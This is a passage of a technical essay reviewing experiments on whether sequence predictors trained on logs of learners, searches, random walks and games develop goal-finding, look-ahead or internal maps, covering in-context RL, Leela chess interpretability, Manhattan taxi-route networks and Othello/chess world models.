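Learning histories take a lot of computation to produce, since each one requires training an agent. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, tried generating imitations instead. For the dark room, they wrote a program that is given the goal's location and walks there. At every step, with probability $\varepsilon$, a random action replaces the program's choice. The experimenters gradually lower $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0, so the agent moves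 at random at first and goes straight to the goal by the end. The log shows steady improvement even though no learning took place.

A transformer trained on these logs nevertheless learned new tasks by trial and error. It found goals in the 16 squares that the experimenters had held back from training, and it succeeded in the key-and-door task and the Watermaze.

How can a network learn to explore from a demonstrator that never had to? A derivation in Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to explain it. Let $x$ be the history so far and $M$ the task, meaning in this case which square holds the goal. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is

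$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M)$$

The ideal predictor averages what the source would do in each task, weighted by how likely that task is. Ma and colleagues offer this as a general account of Algorithm Distillation, but it explains very little when the source is a real learner whose whole history is in the context. The learner doesn't know the task either, so $P(a \mid x, M)$ is the same for every $M$ and the formula reduces to $P(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x)$. The formula becomes informative when the source had information that the context lacks, such as the experience of 99 other agents, attempts too old to fit in the context, or the location of the goal.

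Suppose the rewards so far leave two possible goal squares, one to the left with probability 3/4 and one to the right with probability 1/4, and the noise has faded out. The demonstrator would walk straight to the correct square, so the best forecast is 75% left and 25% right. If the model acts on this forecast, it usually goes left. When no reward appears there, the right square becomes more probable. The model seems to be exploring because it is uncertain about something the demonstrator knew.

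This may also explain why expert records fail. An expert's first steps reveal where the goal is, so a model trained on experts learns to treat the steps in its context as reliable evidence. When the model acts for itself, it treats its own guesses the same way. In the noisy logs, the early steps are random, so only the rewards are good evidence of where the goal is. If this is right, the fading noise works by training the network to rely on the rewards, and the logs' resemblance to learning is incidental. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

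The inner optimization here is mainly inner estimation. The network infers a hidden goal from its context, much as another network infers how fast a cup of coffee cools. Predicting the route to a known square takes almost no search.

Zisman and colleagues also ran versions in which the noise never faded completely, so even the best behaviour in the log was poor. In the dark room, the demonstrator averaged a reward of 6.36 per attempt and the transformer reached 14.08. With the key and door, the figures were 1.0 and 1.74. This is surprising, because a perfect predictor that sampled its actions from its forecasts would reproduce the remaining noise and do no better than the demonstrator. The transformer may have done better by favouring the most likely actions. Random errors are spread over several directions, so the right step can be the most likely one even for an agent that often goes wrong.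 The gain would then come from filtering out noise rather than discovering a better method. When the demonstrator was so noisy that it rarely reached the door, the transformer learned only to find the key.

The speed of the fake improvement also mattered. In the key-and-door task, the transformer gained most when the noise faded over about 2,000 attempts per goal. When it faded over 200 attempts, the log contained too little wandering, and when it faded over 4,000 or 10,000, the change was probably too slow to show within one context.

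The result shows that the source doesn't have to be learning, but it leaves open whether the source must be an optimizer. The program that walks to the goal still counts as an optimizing process under the test of changing its criterion, because it walks equally well to a different square if given one. In the Watermaze, the demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

An inert process could leave a very similar log, though. A ball in a shaken bowl moves at random at first and then, as the shaking slowly dies down, settles at the lowest point, which is in a different place in every bowl. A log of its movements that marks every moment at the lowest point has the same form as the logs with fading noise. A network trained on thousands of these logs would have to estimate where each bowl's lowest point was, and a robot steered by its forecasts would probably head there. Zisman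 and colleagues did not run this experiment, but it is hard to see how the loss could depend on whether a ball or a program produced the log. If it doesn't, inert records could also produce a network that finds goals by trial and error.

### Longer memories and other sources

Later research has mostly tried to reduce the resources these methods need or loosen their data requirements. The 2026 survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable" and groups the fading noise with other ways of editing logs to make improvement easier to learn. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) instead changes the weight of each logged action in the loss. An older alternative, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, reads a set of past interactions, which can be random, and predicts the best action.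 It doesn't need a record of learning, but someone has to supply the best actions for training.

Ma and colleagues address the length of the context. In their version of Algorithm Distillation, from September 2026, one transformer compresses old parts of the log into a fixed number of internal tokens, and another predicts actions from those tokens and the most recent steps. They tested it on interrupted bandit tasks, in which the learner makes 50 pulls, then takes random actions that earn no reward, then makes 50 more pulls on the same arms. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation with an equally short context lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation with a long context handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length in its training data, but did much worse at 100 or 200. The version with compressed memory matched UCB at both of those longer lengths.

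It also scored higher than ordinary Algorithm Distillation in the dark room, with about a fifth of the computation per action. On the task with the key and door, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer beat both, but it needs the best actions in its training data. With the compressed memory, what the network has estimated from experience can remain after the text of that experience is gone, though this isn't a new form of inner optimization. Because the memory has a fixed size, it would be a convenient place to probe for those estimates.

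### Predicting the result of a search

In the logs of learners, the network could build up a search one action at a time. A chess network called Leela doesn't have this option. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the *policy* part of the network assigns a probability to each legal move, and the *value* part estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then explores continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe its rule. At each position, it follows the move with the highest

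$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

where $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions found beyond that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits it has had, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. A move the policy likes gets early visits. If the positions beyond it turn out badly, $Q$ falls and the visits go elsewhere.

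The visit counts are the policy's training target. If 600 of 800 visits go to one move, the target gives that move 75%. The policy's loss is the average log loss over moves, weighted by the target's probabilities. Visit counts are outcome records because they summarize the search without listing the lines it examined. Any look-ahead by the network therefore has to happen in its single pass through 15 layers.

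Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for look-ahead in Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela is unusually easy to study because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and information about a move tends to sit on the square where the piece lands. They used puzzles in which one move wins, removed those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

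If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the activations on h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. The experimenters changed each board slightly, in a way that altered Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into Leela's processing of the original, one square at a time. In one of the middle layers, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square reduced them by 0.55 on average.

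They also found that one of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions, often carries this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the experimenters blocked those heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, so that the network couldn't compute what a rook on h4 would attack, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

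A simple probe predicted the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

This evidence comes only from selected puzzles, however. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in quiet positions. They also studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search.

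### Further ahead, and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes could still decode the seventh move better from the trained network than from a random one, but not at all reliably. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The head that carries information back from the third move was most important when the line ended in checkmate, and another head mattered more when it didn't.

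To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely, as any method of choosing between two moves would predict. Patching the square of the third move in one line also often raised the odds of the first move in the other, so a line's prospects two turns later affect the choice between first moves. This is the best evidence here for modelled search, because it includes candidates and something that works like a score for each.

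Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network's behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The head from the checkmate puzzles responds most strongly when two consecutive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, which resembles a memorized template for a sacrifice. However, it responds to this arrangement whether it occurs at moves one to three or further along the line. A search needs reusable steps of this kind, although a good enough collection of templates might have them too. Cruz suggests testing networks on chess with slightly altered rules.

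The two possibilities overlap. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are some 22 billion sequences of seven moves, and a network with 15 layers can examine only a tiny fraction of them. It needs learned patterns to narrow the choice to a few lines. Leela's tree search needs them too, and gets them from the policy. The network can reasonably be described as having learned a short, selective look-ahead that is guided by patterns and works in some kinds of position. Since it is trained only to predict how a search will distribute its visits, this is a limited form of modelled search. It falls far short of the full procedure, because the search that produces the training targets typically makes more than 800 visits for one puzzle.

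### Solutions that the network computes and then drops

In a study revised in 2026, Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela sometimes computes the solution and then outputs something else. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's own output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but another move ranked first in the final output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

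A middle layer might find the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results were much the same: the square of the third move and its connection back to the first move both mattered, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead pointed to the winning move, but something later in the network outweighed it.

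The moves suggest why the puzzles were forgotten. In 87% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Another engine's handwritten scores for features such as king safety, used to measure what each layer favours, show a shift toward safe play in the last layers. The experimenters therefore changed the activations by adding a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this at the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Adding random directions had a much smaller effect.

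The intervention shows that a preference for safety helps to decide these puzzles, but not that the intervention merely reveals an answer the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved. Overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had been getting wrong and failed 129 it had been getting right. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so any push toward aggression should improve the score.

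Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the training target itself is cautious, which would make the network's quiet move a correct prediction. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the network's quiet move is a poor prediction of the search as well as a bad move.

Removing the last layer, however, lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670. On puzzles that the full network solves, the final forecast is closer to the search target than the previous layer's forecast in over 90% of cases, but on the forgotten puzzles it is further away in more than 75%. (The sorting exaggerates both figures, because a puzzle's group depends on whether the final answer was right.) Training lowers the average loss, and a bias toward safe moves can do that even if it ruins the forecast in rare positions where a sacrifice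 wins. A predictor can contain a working look-ahead and still produce an answer determined by a rule of thumb that takes little computation, which fits Kulveit's picture of prediction as a problem of cognitive economy.

The forgotten puzzles also count against the idea that the policy has a goal of winning. In 97% of them, Leela's value part rates the position after the solution above the position after the move the policy chose, so a system that picked moves by that rating would play the solution. The evidence isn't decisive, because those ratings come from separate runs on the later positions, and a single run of the policy may never compute them. But none of the chess experiments found outputs that departed from the search target in order to win more games.

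### A network that helped to make its own data

Leela's training data come from an optimizer that contains a version of Leela. The policy suggests which moves to explore, the search corrects some of these suggestions, and the resulting visit counts train the next policy. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied did not go through this loop itself, but its developers trained it to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier, closely related model.

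This makes the result harder to interpret. Part of each target reflects the earlier network's policy, which a similar network can reproduce without any search. The rest reflects what the search found beyond that policy. Because every generation's search starts from the previous generation's policy, the targets stay slightly ahead of what the network has learned, which is an unusually good curriculum for look-ahead. A network that had to predict a strong, unrelated engine from the start might learn rules of thumb first and never get past them. The shared layers also learn to predict the results of games and how many moves remain, so those tasks may have contributed to the look-ahead.

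Networks trained on independent sources would help to separate these effects. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained one on evaluations by the engine Stockfish, and it plays about as well as Leela's policy. Jenner and colleagues conjecture that it may look ahead internally. Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of human players, offers another comparison because a user can set the rating of the player it should imitate. No copy of Maia took part in those players' games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that, as the rating rises and the weights stay fixed, the layers that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie deeper in the network. This would be expected if predicting a better player took more steps of computation. But a player can recognize a fork from the pattern on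 the board without looking far ahead, so the extra depth need not be search.

None of these experiments includes an inert source for comparison. Leela shows that training on records of a search can produce look-ahead, and the fading-noise experiment shows that a network trained on data from a source that never learned can still learn by trial and error. Testing whether the optimizer in the data made the difference would require comparing networks trained on the same kind of sequence, produced with and without an optimizer.

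## Experiments that compare random walks with shortest routes

In the closest existing tests of the claim, researchers record movement through the same world twice, once using random walks and once using shortest routes. They then train a network on each record and compare what the networks learn.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each record names a starting point and a destination, lists the turns between them as compass directions, and closes with an end marker. They prepared three sets of rides:

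- *Shortest routes.* They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method, to find the shortest route between them.
- *Noisy routes.* They lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and searched again. They did this with 50 different sets of street lengths.
- *Random walks.* They picked a starting intersection and a length of between 3 and 100 at random, then took a random street at every step. The destination in the record is simply where the walk stopped.

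The route planner is an optimizing process and the random walk is an inert one. One transformer was trained on the planner's routes and another on the random walks, each to predict the next turn.

All three networks did well on ordinary tests. For pairs of intersections that were not in the training data, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 91% accuracy.

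The networks did poorly on the stricter tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The random-walk network met this condition in half of the cases, the shortest-route network in 10% and the noisy-route network in 5%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's own rides, which had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct rides with random errors added at the network's error rate was much better, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain these flaws. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

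The networks differed more on detours. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the moves, the shortest-route network completed 8% of its rides, the noisy-route network completed 3%, and the random-walk network completed essentially all of them. The random-walk network still completed 74% when random turns replaced 75% of the moves.

Some of these tests are biased against the networks that learned from a route planner. They count a continuation as possible only if the network gives every step in it a probability of at least 1%. Suppose streets lead north, east and west from an intersection, and the shortest route goes north. The best forecast gives north all the probability, so the test treats the other two streets as missing from the network's map, even if the network represents them. This flaw can't explain streets missing from the random-walk network's results, because a random walker uses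 every street.

### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same trained networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. To read the taxi's location during a new ride, they picked the intersection with the closest average. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer on at least 90% of visits.

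To test whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its real location and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. The network then usually chose the turn that would have been correct from the false location. This worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

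The network also represents the streets. Probes used its activations during ordinary rides to predict which intersection each legal turn would lead to, and they were right 89.2% of the time at intersections that had been left out when the probes were fitted.

Overlap between the network's internal representations of intersections can explain its bad driving directions. It represents 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation among these representations lies in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, interference can make the network treat the taxi as if it were somewhere else. The network may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true location. Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar representations, and confusing two of them leaves the next turn legal. The network can recover the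 taxi's position from the earlier part of the ride.

The test that produced the strange map made the harmful mix-ups more common. Its destinations were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in the training data, so the model was often still far from its destination late in a ride. Situations with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test, but they account for 57% of the rides that left the street network. When the experimenters reinforced the correct location after every move, the share of rides that stayed legal rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

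This is good evidence that the random-walk network has a map and sometimes loses track of its location on it. This may also explain why random errors produced a better-looking map, since the network's errors are often correct turns for other intersections. But reinforcing the location raised success on difficult detours only from 63% to 72%, so the network probably has other problems too.

### A compass in all three networks

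Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks that had learned from a route planner:

| | Shortest routes | Noisy routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Rides in the training data | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
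| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets: next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Compass: median steering error | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Training on random walks produced by far the best map, but the first row of percentages probably exaggerates the gap. In a separate test on the shortest-route network, a trained probe read the location with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% using the averages. That network does represent the taxi's location, but not reliably as one fixed direction for each intersection. At intersections the probe had not seen during fitting, its accuracy fell to about 50% for the shortest-route network and 33% for the noisy-route one, compared with over 99% for the random-walk networks. So the networks trained on planned routes seem to lack a regular scheme for representing places.

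The last row of the table matters most for the claim. A *goal compass* is a part of the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, Beckmann and colleagues sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination and averaged the activations in each group. They used these averages to define a plane in which the angle gives the bearing. Then they set the angle and let the network drive for up to 12 moves. In the random-walk network, the median difference between the chosen bearing and the direction of travel was 18.1°. The difference would be about 90° if the compass had no effect, and the smallest difference the street layout allows is about 1°.

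Steering also worked in the other two networks. In the random-walk network, the experimenters also removed the compass, and the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. More than 99% of moves were still legal.

If goal-directed machinery came only from training on records of optimizers, the random-walk network shouldn't have a compass, because no walker in its training data was trying to get anywhere.

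### Why an aimless walk produces a compass

This happens because the record names the destination before the first turn. The predictor therefore has to forecast the steps of a walk given its endpoint, and a walk conditioned on its endpoint drifts toward it.

Suppose the walker is at intersection $i$ with $m$ steps left, and the record says that the walk ends at $g$. Let $P(i \to j)$ be the probability that a random walker at $i$ steps to $j$, and let $R_m(i)$ be the probability that a random walker who starts at $i$ is at $g$ after exactly $m$ steps. The chance of stepping to $j$ and then ending at $g$ is the product of two terms, the chance of the step and the chance of finishing from there. Dividing by the total chance of ending at $g$ gives

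$$P(\text{next} = j \mid i, g, m) = \frac{P(i \to j)\, R_{m-1}(j)}{R_m(i)} \;\propto\; P(i \to j)\, R_{m-1}(j)$$

This is a standard result about random walks. De Bruyne, Majumdar and Schehr (2021) use it in *Generating discrete-time constrained random walks and Lévy flights* to simulate walks that must end in a particular place. The result applies directly to Beckmann and colleagues' data, although they don't derive their compass from it.

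Suppose a walker on a line moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and a record shows the walker at +2 after four steps. If the first step was up, the walker had to gain 1 more in the remaining three steps, which takes two ups and a down. Three of the eight possible sequences do this. If the first step was down, the walker had to gain 3 in three steps, which only one of the eight sequences does. Given the record, the probability that the first step was up is therefore 3/4, compared with 1/2 without it.

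In general, a walker on this line who has to finish a distance $d$ higher with $m$ steps left steps up with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{m}\right)$$

With 40 steps left instead of four, the probability in the example would be only 0.525. The drift gets stronger as fewer steps remain.

The taxi network has a harder task because its records don't include the length of the walk. It has to average over the possible lengths, weighted by how likely each one is given the destination and the ride so far. *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (2022) gives the corresponding average for continuous random motion with an uncertain end time. On the line, suppose a walk is equally likely to have two steps or four. Walks of either length end at +2 a quarter of the time, so both lengths are still equally likely once the destination is known to be +2. The first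 step is always upward in a two-step walk to +2 and has a 3/4 chance of being upward in a four-step one, so the overall chance of an upward first step is 7/8.

When the taxi reaches its destination, the network gives the end marker an average probability of only 0.55. Uncertainty about the length probably explains this too, since walkers in these records often pass through their destination before they stop there.

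The formula is a surprisingly good fit for the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues found. It has two factors, one for which streets exist and one for how promising the next intersection is. The network has one mechanism that favors legal turns and another, the compass, that favors turns toward the destination. Both add to the scores that the network converts into probabilities, so their effects on the probabilities multiply, as the formula's factors do. The compass only approximates the second factor, which depends on the whole street network and the time left as well as on the bearing.

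Planners also use that second factor. In reinforcement learning, the *value function* gives the reward an agent can expect from each state. For a walk with a fixed end, *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) obtains the value function from the fraction of random paths that reach that end. An agent that always moved to the neighbor with the highest value would be pursuing the destination. A predictor of random walks also does better if it estimates these values, but it uses them only to set the probability of each turn.

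Beckmann and colleagues came close to turning the predictor into such an agent. They found a single direction in the activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Normally, 95% of rides end at the destination, and those rides are 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. When they pushed the activations along this direction, the ratio fell to 1.26, and 89% of rides ended at the destination. Pushing the opposite way made the taxi wander more, and only 42% of rides ended at the destination.

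The formula suggests that this direction could encode an estimate of the time remaining, because a walker with barely enough steps left has to go almost straight. The network does shift toward directness late in long rides, as this would predict, but nobody has tested the idea.

This is a case of premise 4, that a model can reuse its machinery for optimization of its own, except that here the experimenters reused the machinery, not the model. After training, the network predicted aimless walks, but the experimenters got it to find fairly efficient routes by making a small change to its activations.

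The random walk is still not an optimizing process. The predictor works backward because the log gives the destination before the turns, just as the list of products and prime factors gives each product before its factors. If the log gave the turns first, working out the direction to the destination would not help predict them.

The compass also doesn't show that any of the three networks searches, because it points toward the destination without comparing routes. The shortest-route network is the most likely to search, since it had to reproduce the output of a search, but its 97% success on unseen pairs of intersections is weak evidence that it does. Any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so an average training ride of about 38 moves contains about 740 shortest routes. The whole training set contains about two billion, while the city has 21 million ordered pairs of intersections.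 Many of those two billion routes are repeats, but the network could probably still find most unseen routes by reusing memorized pieces of training routes.

### Routes across small grids

In Manhattan the streets are always the same, so a network can store the map in its weights. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* by using four-by-four grids and giving the locations new two-letter names in every sequence. The network therefore has to work out the layout from its context, which is inner estimation.

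One network trained on random walks of 120 steps with no named destination. It learned to predict a legal next step and the name of the location that step leads to. It was always right after two or three steps of context, but its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps, then was above 96% beyond 30 steps. Early in a walk, the network tends to predict that the walker will turn back, which is a safe answer, probably because the previous location is the only neighbor whose name has appeared. Accuracy may dip because the context becomes too long for this strategy while it is still too short to reveal the layout.

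The random-walk network did form a map. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a probe could read each location's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The experimenters then erased the activations for all the earlier compass directions and tested whether the network could complete loops of four to 12 steps. It almost always failed when they erased the activations in the early layers. Erasing them from the eighth layer on made no difference, so by then the network had already combined the directions into a position. The network also reached 98.3% accuracy on five-by-five grids, which were larger than any in training.

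A second network learned to plan a shortest route between two locations, given a walk that visited all 16 locations exactly once. It scored 100%. But on five-by-five grids, it found only 3.6% of the routes from one edge to the opposite edge, which need four moves in the same direction. Such routes are impossible on a smaller grid. When the experimenters erased the earlier directions in this network, performance recovered only gradually from layer to layer, with no point at which the network switched to using a finished map.

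The 98.3% score measures how often a single step was legal, while the 3.6% score measures how often a complete route was optimal, so the gap between them doesn't show that a predictor learns geography from aimless records but not from optimized ones. The planning network also scored 0% with every context length except the one it had trained on, 16 locations. A walk that covers a five-by-five grid visits 25 locations, so the longer context may account for much of the failure.

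A third network strengthens the case against that conclusion. Baumgartner and colleagues trained the planning network further on the same kind of task, with shortest routes still as the target but random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context. It succeeded on 78% of edge-to-edge routes in the larger grids, so most of the original failure can't have come from having an optimizer's routes as the target. The more varied contexts are the more likely reason for the improvement, though the extra training may have helped too. The network still relied on the earlier directions in every layer, so it became more flexible without learning the random-walk network's method.

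The planning task also has a simple shortcut. On an open grid, any route that never moves away from its destination is a shortest route, so a network that has the coordinates of the start and destination can find one without comparing alternatives. The experiment therefore can't provide much evidence about whether training on records of search leads a network to search.

### Board games played well and at random

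Game records allow a similar comparison, since players can try to win or choose legal moves at random. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on championship games of the board game Othello and another on random legal games. They tested how well each network predicted the next move in unseen games of the kind it was trained on. The championship network's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network. The best probes for reading the board from a network's activations got 9.4% of squares wrong for the championship network and 1.7% for the random-game network.

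Vafa and colleagues ran their stricter tests on the same two networks. One test checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board. The random-game network passed 98% of the time, while the championship network almost never did. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game network.

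The random-game network trained on 20 million games, almost 180 times as many as the championship network, which trained on about 112,000. Because of this difference, the results may not mean that good play makes poor training data.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compares chess networks of the same size, trained for the same number of passes, one on 500,000 random games and the other on 500,000 high-quality games. The random-game network predicted legal moves 96.3% of the time and the other 96.4%. A probe identified 84% of board squares correctly from the random-game network and 90% from the other. Each network was tested on its own kind of game, and the high-quality games are shorter, so the probe result may partly reflect easier positions. Legal predictions and probe accuracy both rose with much larger training sets, reaching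 99.9% and 96% with 10 million random games.

Balogh and Jelasity also made the networks play against an opponent that moves at random. A network failed a game if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The network trained on random games failed in 95% of games, and the one trained on high-quality games failed in 82%. If only illegal moves count as failures, the network trained on random games did better, failing in 61% of games compared with 72%. So neither kind of record has a clear advantage when the amounts of data are equal.

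Another of their comparisons tests the claim even more directly. They trained networks on the same high-quality games to spread probability evenly over the legal moves instead of predicting the player's move. On the 500,000 high-quality games, this changed the share of legal moves from 96.4% to 96.7% and the probe's accuracy from 90% to 88%. Training the network to predict a strong player's decisions made little difference to how well it represented the board.

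Training on good games leaves a network weak in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity trained one on 16 million human games and tested it against an opponent that looks for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data, 67% of games that began with 20 random moves, and 86% of games that began with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such networks look more reliable than they are because predicting strong moves keeps their games close to the ones they trained on. The same weakness could explain the detour results in Manhattan, because a shortest-route network's training data includes no taxis that have taken a wrong turn.

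### What else differed between the records

Network size can't explain the shortest-route network's poor map. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a smaller random-walk network, trained by another group. It has about 85 million weights in its layers, as many as the shortest-route network, but in 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones. It matched the larger random-walk network at reading intersections, reading 99.7% of them correctly on at least 90% of visits. It did somewhat worse on the other map measures, but still far better than the shortest-route network. For example, teleporting usually worked at 88.5% of intersections, and the street probes were right 81.9% of the time.

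The amount of data is a more serious problem. Beckmann and colleagues followed a network of this smaller design through training. After 1,500 updates it had processed about 100 million tokens, slightly less than the whole set of shortest routes. At that point only 8.8% of intersections met the 90% standard, the street probes were right 20.5% of the time, and the compass had an error of 24.6°. These figures are close to the shortest-route network's 12.7%, 23.5% and 25.8°. The shortest-route network may simply have had too little data to develop a map, whoever chose the routes. (It did lag behind on legal turns, but a route planner seldom uses some legal turns.)

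This doesn't explain the noisy-route network. Counting repeats, it trained on 8.4 billion tokens, while the smaller random-walk design reached 95% on the main map measure after about 2 billion. The likelier explanation is that the noisy routes cover the map less thoroughly. They all connect pairs of places from the same few million taxi rides, and each route is biased toward efficient streets. The random walks start anywhere and take every exit equally often. A street that no efficient route uses doesn't help predict efficient routes, so training on those routes doesn't push a network to represent it.

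Randomness itself could matter, because random steps help training get started. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer can learn to predict random walks optimally, but if its weights start at zero, it does no better than guessing on walks that always move the same way. Random starting weights may remove this problem. The noisy-route network's poor map suggests that adding some randomness to the records isn't enough to produce a good one.

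The grid networks also differed in their training signal. The random-walk network received one at each of its 120 steps. For the planning networks, the loss excluded the context and covered only the route, which averages about four locations. The random-walk network therefore received far more training per grid in working out where things were.

A clean experiment would vary how the next turn is chosen while keeping the places the taxi visits the same. Random walks would bring the taxi to each intersection, every record would name a destination, and the loss would score only the next turn. That turn would come from a random walk that ends at the destination in one version and from a route planner in another. A third version could use a fixed rule with no goal, such as always leaving by the first exit clockwise from the street the taxi arrived on. This rule is as predictable as a planner,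 and forecasting it still requires a map. The networks would have the same design, starting weights, number of updates and set of earlier moves.

The experimenters could also vary the strength of the optimization gradually. They could draw each route, from among those of up to 100 moves, with a probability proportional to

$$(\text{probability under a random walk}) \times e^{-\beta \times \text{length}}$$

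and score its first turn. At $\beta = 0$ this gives an aimless walk with a known end, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the shortest route. If optimizers have a special effect on predictors, it should grow with $\beta$.

Existing comparisons measure maps and compasses, not search. Testing the new networks for search would require experiments like those on the chess network Leela, in which researchers looked for representations of future moves and alternative lines of play. An experimenter could choose an intersection where two routes are almost equally short and patch the activations that represent a street farther along one of them. If this changed the probability the network assigns to the first turn onto the other route, that would be evidence that it compares the two.

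## Observations of large models trained on weather, proteins and text

Some large models are trained on records that are almost entirely of one kind. Weather data describe an inert process, while protein sequences are a product of natural selection, which is an optimizing process. Text mixes both kinds of record with everything else people write about. If only records of optimizing processes push a predictor toward inner optimization, protein models should contain more of it than weather models.

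### Forecasting hurricanes

Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric records and an expert-curated archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. It predicts a slightly later state of the atmosphere from the current one, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 100 km.

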